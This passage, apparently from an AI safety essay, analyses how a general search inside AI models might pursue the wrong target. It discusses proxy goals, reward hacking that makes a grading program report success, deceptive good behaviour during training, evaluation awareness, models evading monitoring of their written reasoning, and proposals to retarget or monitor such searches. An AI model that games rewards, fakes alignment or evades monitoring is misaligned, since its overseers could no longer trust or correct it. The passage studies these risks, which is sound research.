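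Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with what such a search would aim at. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and searches with different targets can behave the same way on the training tasks. Suppose every maze in training has a lamp above the exit. A network that searches for lamps then gets the same score as one that searches for exits. The target matters more the better the search generalizes. In a building with lamps everywhere except above the exit, a crude heuristic might just get lost, while a good general search would efficiently lead to the wrong place.

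More varied training would help with the lamps, since some mazes would have none, but it wouldn't help with a clue that all the environments share. In reinforcement learning, a program usually decides whether the model succeeded. In those environments, "do what the user asked" and "make the program report success" earn the same reward unless the program makes mistakes, in which case the second earns more. Adding more environments of this kind therefore wouldn't favour doing what the user asked.

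Hubinger and colleagues also described a case that testing might miss, in which a system with a different target behaves well during training because it understands that developers would otherwise change it. This remains a hypothesis about frontier models, but one of its conditions, that a model can tell when it is being tested, is getting easier to meet. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. A model can recognise a test without having a hidden aim, but good behaviour in tests is now weaker evidence that a model has the intended target.

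A general search might also make alignment easier. In another post from 2022, *Just Retarget The Search*, Wentworth proposed changing a system's target directly. His plan assumes that the system has learned concepts close to human ones and contains a general-purpose search that takes its target as an input. Researchers would find the search inside the network and work out how the network represents a target. They would then express the goal they want in that form and replace the old target with it. They would not need to design a reward that reliably produces the right goal during training.

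Some evidence suggests the first step is possible. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed how their networks merged paths, and Cheng and Zhang could reverse a network's answer by copying one internal vector. But those networks had four to eight layers and did one kind of task, and the copied vector held partial results of the search, not its goal. A frontier model may have no single place for a target. The maze network that behaved as if it were filling dead ends had none, since that method doesn't involve a target. A search that sets its own subgoals would store one temporary target after another in the same place, so researchers would have to find the mechanism that chooses them. A powerful search may also exploit any error in the goal that researchers write into it.

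How people can monitor or change a search depends on where it takes place. If it runs in outside software, its target is often a line of code that anyone can read and edit. Editing Astra's route-finder would change where that program looked for routes, but not the model, which would still decide whether to use it. If the search takes place in written reasoning, people can read the plan as it forms, as long as the text reflects the real computation. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks. That is mildly reassuring, since dangerous plans are likely to be hard tasks. OpenAI's findings for GPT-6.2 Astra are less reassuring, because in some tests it evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. If the search is in the weights, or in internal vectors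 passed from step to step, people can follow it only with interpretability tools that don't yet work at this scale.

If design is the limit, there may be more warning, because people would add the missing piece on purpose. It could be a longer-lasting memory, internal reasoning in vectors or an objective that rewards learning across attempts. Developers could test a system thoroughly before and after each such change, and regulators could ask them to report it. But the warning might be short, and someone other than the developer might make the change. Two memory settings tripled Sol's score on unfamiliar games after its release, with no new training, and Robocurve doubled a robot's success rate by changing its controls. An evaluation that uses only one harness can miss abilities that the same weights show in another.
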